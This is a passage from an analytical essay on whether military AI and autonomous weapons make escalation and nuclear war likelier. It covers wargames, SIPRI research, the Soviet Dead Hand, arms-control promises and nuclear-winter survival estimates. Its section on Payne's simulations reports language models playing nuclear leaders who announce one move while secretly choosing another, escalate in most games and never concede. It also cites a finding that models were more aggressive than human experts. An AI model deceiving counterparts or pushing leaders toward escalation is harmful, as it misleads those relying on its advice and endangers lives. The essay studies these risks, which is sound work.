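RAND concluded from its wargame that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda's account only partly supports this. Most of the moves look like ordinary crisis decisions, in which each side had time to misread the other and choose a response. Fukuda attributes the escalation to the confusion that China's AI caused and to the players' readiness to attack uncrewed machines. If that is right, the wargame is stronger evidence that autonomous weapons make people more willing to take steps that lead to war than that the weapons would start one by themselves.

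RAND also found that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines were exposed to danger, which is mostly how the Americans and Japanese set up their forces. It was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were exposed, as on the Chinese side. The first arrangement was more cautious, but it left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves, so a real military might not choose it.

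RAND called its work exploratory, and other players might have behaved differently. One game also cannot show how much the autonomous weapons contributed to the outcome, because that would require matching games without them.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a participant's account of a game at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes a more direct failure. Players acting as Chinese military leaders could use an AI system that would choose a response to an American attack faster than any human. Because the system had reached only 95 per cent accuracy in tests, the players insisted on giving the final order to fire. The system still set off a crisis a few days later. Designers of crisis games often write such failures into the scenario. If the organisers did so here, the game is evidence of how people handle such an accident, but offers little evidence of how likely one is. League and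 Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed rivals and admit that nobody knows why such players escalate.

### Whether a clash would become a war

Bogosian concedes much of this and expects escalation problems to get somewhat worse overall. But flash crashes in financial markets often don't lead to recessions, and similarly, a sudden firefight between machines often won't lead to a war. After the first few minutes, governments still have to decide whether to keep fighting, and they can pay compensation for a lost machine.

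In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike, then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In RAND's game, the loss of uncrewed aircraft had the opposite result. The real decision deserves more weight than the simulated one, though it is only one case.

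The comparison with markets has a weakness, because military losses such as sunken ships are permanent. Share prices bounced back in 2010 because the companies were still worth as much as they had been that morning. Both governments would be free to stop after a clash that destroyed one drone, but losing half a fleet or several hundred sailors would leave one side weaker and afraid of what might come next. Bogosian's argument is therefore strong for small clashes and much less reassuring for big ones, and Scharre claims that fast networks could turn a small clash into a big one before anybody intervenes.

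Fast machines may also prevent wars. A state planning a surprise attack hopes to catch people asleep or confused, and Bogosian argues that it would be less likely to attack if the defences could respond immediately. This is plausible, but defences that respond immediately without human approval will also respond to false alarms. The net effect depends on how often they would deter an attack and how often they would cause an accident.

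Bogosian cites a 1984 argument by Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito that an arms race can make war less likely if it leaves both sides able to deter each other. Bogosian also sees a tension in Aguirre's case, which holds both that leaders will see these weapons as safe to use and that the weapons are very likely to cause escalation. Leaders can misjudge the risk. The players who sank the submarine in RAND's game probably did not expect missiles to hit their fleet. But if the danger became widely known, governments would be more careful.

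### Lives saved and lives risked

Aguirre and Bogosian disagreed over numbers in the comments under Aguirre's paper. Bogosian began with the 87,000 people a year then dying in conflicts involving states. If automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 21,750 lives a year, or roughly 650,000 over thirty years.

Aguirre cited estimates of between 0.5 and 20 per cent for the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, with one to seven billion deaths. He calculated that raising the chance by a tenth of its value would cause between 500,000 and 150 million expected deaths. Bogosian's figure of 650,000 exceeds the very bottom of that range, but Bogosian assumed four billion deaths and a 10 per cent chance of war, which gives 40 million expected deaths for the same proportional increase. He agreed that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered much more than some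 of the weapons' direct effects.

The break-even point is easy to find. If a nuclear war would kill four billion people, the increase in its probability that cancels the lives saved is

650,000 ÷ 4,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016, or about 0.016 percentage points.

A rise in the risk of war from 10 per cent to 10.016 per cent over thirty years would be enough to reach the break-even point. If the war killed one billion people, the break-even rise would be 0.065 percentage points. Conflicts have killed more than Bogosian's figure of 87,000 people a year since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but doubling that figure would only double the break-even point.

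This arithmetic works equally well whether automation raises or lowers the probability of nuclear war, so it does not show that automation raises it. Someone who thinks a rise and an equal fall are equally likely should expect no change, and should then count the soldiers' lives saved in the weapons' favour. Aguirre needs a reason to think a rise is more likely. His best reasons are the flash-war argument and the claim that autonomous weapons make attacking politically easier.

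### Attempts at restraint

The Future of Life Institute wants to ban weapons that target people, but this would do little to prevent a flash war, which could begin among boats, aircraft and missiles that target each other. Scharre thinks a total ban is unrealistic and would prefer something like the circuit breakers that halt trading for everyone on an exchange. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has proposed such safeguards for military AI. But a navy, unlike an exchange, can halt only its own machines, and it may lose the battle if it pauses while the enemy keeps shooting.

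Safety rules for peacetime are easier for a country to adopt on its own. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution about how uncrewed vehicles could avoid colliding with Chinese ones. The experts who played it concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that an accident at sea could be one of the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China, so even modest rules about collisions might help a lot.

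Broader rules are further off. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014 without producing a treaty, and in 2020 Aguirre noted that the United States was arguing against one. In November 2026 governments agreed to further talks aimed at drafting rules, but nobody has settled whether those rules will be legally binding. The Pentagon has moved faster. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe its Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of uncrewed vehicles within 18 to 24 months. In December 2026 officials were still setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command.

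## Whether military AI makes nuclear war likelier, and whether that would be existential

Aguirre's arithmetic counts against military AI only if the technology makes nuclear war more likely. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) studied that question for two years. It published three volumes of essays in 2019 and 2020, covering the Euro-Atlantic region, East Asia and South Asia, and finished in June 2020 with *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues. At workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York, the researchers asked specialists in AI, arms control and nuclear strategy how nuclear-armed states might use AI and how that would affect the risk of war.

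The SIPRI researchers mainly warned that a state that put AI into its nuclear forces too early could turn a crisis into a nuclear war through a malfunction or a mistake. But in SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Lora Saalman said she thought AI was unlikely to be the trigger for nuclear use, because regional tensions and misread signals would matter too. Vincent Boulanin, the lead author, acknowledged that much of the subject was speculative, since governments had said little about AI in their nuclear forces.

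Even if Saalman's caveat holds, AI could still be a risk factor by making leaders more likely to mishandle a crisis that began for other reasons.

### Automating the launch

The most alarming use of AI would be to let it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came close to automating that decision without AI in 1985, when it put into service Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the country's leaders.

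David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how the Soviet system worked. The leadership would switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and communication with the leaders had been lost, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version with no officers in the bunker, but the military rejected it.

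Perimeter may even have made the Soviet Union less likely to fire by mistake, because a leader who is sure that somebody will retaliate has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build its own version using AI, arguing that newer missiles leave a president little time to respond, but few people have supported the proposal.

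Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, is a less clear-cut case. It will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. A person would presumably still order the attack, but might find it hard to call the drone back.

### AI outside the launch decision

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 SIPRI paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, argues that conventional military AI could also affect nuclear decisions, because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites are used to detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. If a state used AI to hack an enemy satellite that served both purposes, the enemy might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

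Military AI could leave leaders less time to check a report or ask a rival government what is going on before they decide how to respond. Software detects enemy movements sooner and suggests a response within seconds, so commanders act sooner and the other side speeds up to match. The lost time matters most for Russia and the United States, which keep missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning. China and India typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would have longer to discover a mistake.

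But the same software could give leaders more time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and AI does not shorten the flight. If software cut the analysis of a warning from ten minutes to one, a president would gain nine minutes to think. In a conventional battle, the enemy's speed might use up the time saved, so the danger is greater in the fighting before a nuclear decision than in the decision itself.

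Software can also mislead the people it advises. Suppose a decision-support system classifies a missile exercise as preparation for an attack and recommends bombing a radar station. The commander can't see how the system reached its conclusion, has little time to ask, and knows that it has usually been right. SIPRI warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The Patriot operator who approved the shot at the British Tornado made this mistake.

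AI is better at predicting where a missile will land than at working out whether a leader is bluffing. This weakness matters when interpreting warnings of an attack. A warning system might catch every real attack but give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is perhaps one in 100,000, about 99 per cent of alarms would be false. In a crisis so bad that the chance of an attack was one in 100 each day, about 90 per cent would be real. The sensor readings might look identical in both cases, so telling them apart would require a judgement about the enemy's intentions.

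In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether an attack was real when a satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. He decided that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve more than five. SIPRI says that AI cannot exercise this kind of doubt "at least for now". Later systems may do better, though they will have very few real nuclear crises to learn from.

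The danger most closely tied to autonomous weapons is the threat to second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile launchers provide this ability because an enemy can't find them all. If their owner believed that AI might be able to track them from satellite and sonar data, and that autonomous drones or missiles might then destroy them, it might fire first in a crisis for fear of losing them, even if the technology didn't work.

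An attacker would need to destroy almost everything, which is much harder against a large arsenal. Suppose each launcher has a 5 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent for 20 launchers, and 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent for 100.

A breakthrough that exposed every launcher at once would make the assumption of independence false. Without one, the arithmetic supports SIPRI's view that large and varied arsenals will probably remain survivable in the near term, while the smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. Fear of advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason China is expanding its nuclear forces.

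Attacks of this kind have already happened. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India attacked infrastructure linked to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war. Neither Russia nor Pakistan used a nuclear weapon in response, but this is only mildly reassuring. If each conflict had a one in ten chance of leading to nuclear use, there would still be about a four in five chance that neither did.

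Autonomous weapons could destroy the targets in such an attack, though software that fires nothing would do much of the searching. These weapons could also speed up the fighting, as in a flash war, leaving leaders less time to decide. Misleading recommendations come from decision-support systems rather than from autonomous weapons. Maas and colleagues list other routes to nuclear war, including cyberattacks on nuclear command and false information reaching leaders during a crisis.

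### Language models in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tried to observe how AI reasons about nuclear war. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. He based the countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

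On each turn both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced a move and secretly chose its actual one, which could differ from the announcement. The models picked from an escalation ladder of 30 options, running from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Any nuclear move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three rungs, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

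Payne's paper reports that in 95 per cent of games both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. It gives the same figure for games in which at least one side reached a score of 450 or higher, where 450 means a tactical nuclear strike on a military target. Accounts of the main result differ. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is about threats, but the same page quotes Payne saying that 95 per cent of games "saw tactical nuclear use".

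Two of the higher rungs, at 850 and 950, are threats, so a model that jumped straight to one of them would count as having used a nuclear weapon without firing one. The figure is therefore sound for nuclear signalling but is only an upper limit for actual use.

Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a lower rung that the accident rule then raised to full-scale war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in all of its games with a time limit, but in only 17 per cent of its open-ended games.

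These games are weak evidence about real command systems, mainly because Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher rung usually gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. In one scenario, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that followed these instructions was playing the game well. In a real command system, AI would be more likely to sort data or draft options for officers, and Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

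His results do show that a model can look cautious in one test and reckless in the next, which is a problem for any military that tests an AI adviser in peacetime and then relies on it in a crisis.

Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. He cites a 2024 comparison in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a simulated crisis between the United States and China to national security experts and to language models. The models were significantly more aggressive, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their behavior. This comparison is better evidence than Payne's games that AI advice could push leaders towards escalation, although the models tested are now old.

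### What governments have promised

Kimball reported in September 2026 that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems to process more information faster. They have published few details, so outsiders can't tell how much the software does or how carefully officers check it.

Most official promises concern the final order to fire. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had made similar promises by June 2025.

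On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including any AI in them. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* points out that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained.

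Three governments that had promised human control voted against a resolution demanding it. Part of the reason may be that their promise covered only the decision to fire, while the resolution also covers the sensors and networks that inform that decision.

Donald Trump and Xi reached a looser understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His reported remarks do not mention nuclear weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

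If governments keep these promises, nobody will build a version of Perimeter that can launch without officers. But in the dangers SIPRI describes, a person still gives the order, whether in a hurry, on bad advice or out of fear of losing the weapons. Kimball therefore also wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would probably help more than another promise about human control, because leaders who can safely wait have time to question a warning.

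### Whether humanity would survive

A full nuclear war between Russia and the United States would pass any threshold for a global catastrophe, but sceptics doubt that it would end humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord used his own judgement, rather than a model, to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He put it at about one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in ten from AI of all kinds.

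*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, concludes that an AI system probably could not exterminate humanity with nuclear weapons, even if it set off all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and widely scattered, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Burning the most fuel-rich places on Earth would also put less soot into the air than the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs. This is strong evidence that nuclear war would not directly cause extinction, because a real war would almost certainly use fewer weapons and aim them less widely.

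The death toll of a nuclear war depends heavily on nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities rose into the stratosphere and blocked sunlight for years. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between Russia and the United States could put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere and kill more than five billion people, mostly from hunger.

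In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory led by Jon Reisner modelled a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had simulated a suburb with too little to burn and had stopped the simulation too soon. The two groups mainly disagree about how much of a city would burn and how high the smoke would rise, which nobody can test directly.

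Humanity would probably survive whoever is right, though the death toll could differ by billions. Even under Xia and Robock's estimate, about three billion people would survive, roughly the world's population in 1960. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who had worked with Robock on earlier models, put the chance that 150 million tonnes of soot would leave no survivors at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Ord notes that places such as New Zealand might avoid the worst of the cooling.

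Humanity could survive a nuclear war and still lose most of its future, if civilisation collapsed and never recovered. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied civilisational collapse in 2020, thought it very unlikely that even a war that killed 90 per cent of people would lead directly to extinction. It is harder to say whether the survivors would rebuild an industrial society, or what sort of government they would live under, because there is no comparable case to learn from. They would have much less coal and oil within easy reach than the people who first industrialised, but they would inherit books, scrap metal and domesticated crops.

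War could do more damage to humanity's future as a risk factor. A war between great powers, or the fear of one, might lead governments to develop biological weapons or to drop precautions with advanced AI, and a devastated world would cope badly with whatever came next. Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. He put the total at one in six, so the part that depends on great-power war is

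1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60, or about 1.7 per cent.

Ord's estimate of the existential risk from great-power war is about 17 times his estimate for nuclear war itself. If military AI made both kinds of war a tenth more likely, and the risks rose in proportion, it would add about one in 10,000 to existential risk through nuclear war and one in 600 through great-power war. These two figures overlap and rest on guesses, so only the rough difference in size means much. Ord's larger estimate also includes wars that never go nuclear and the effects of preparing for wars that never happen, so military AI could add to existential risk even if nobody used a nuclear weapon.
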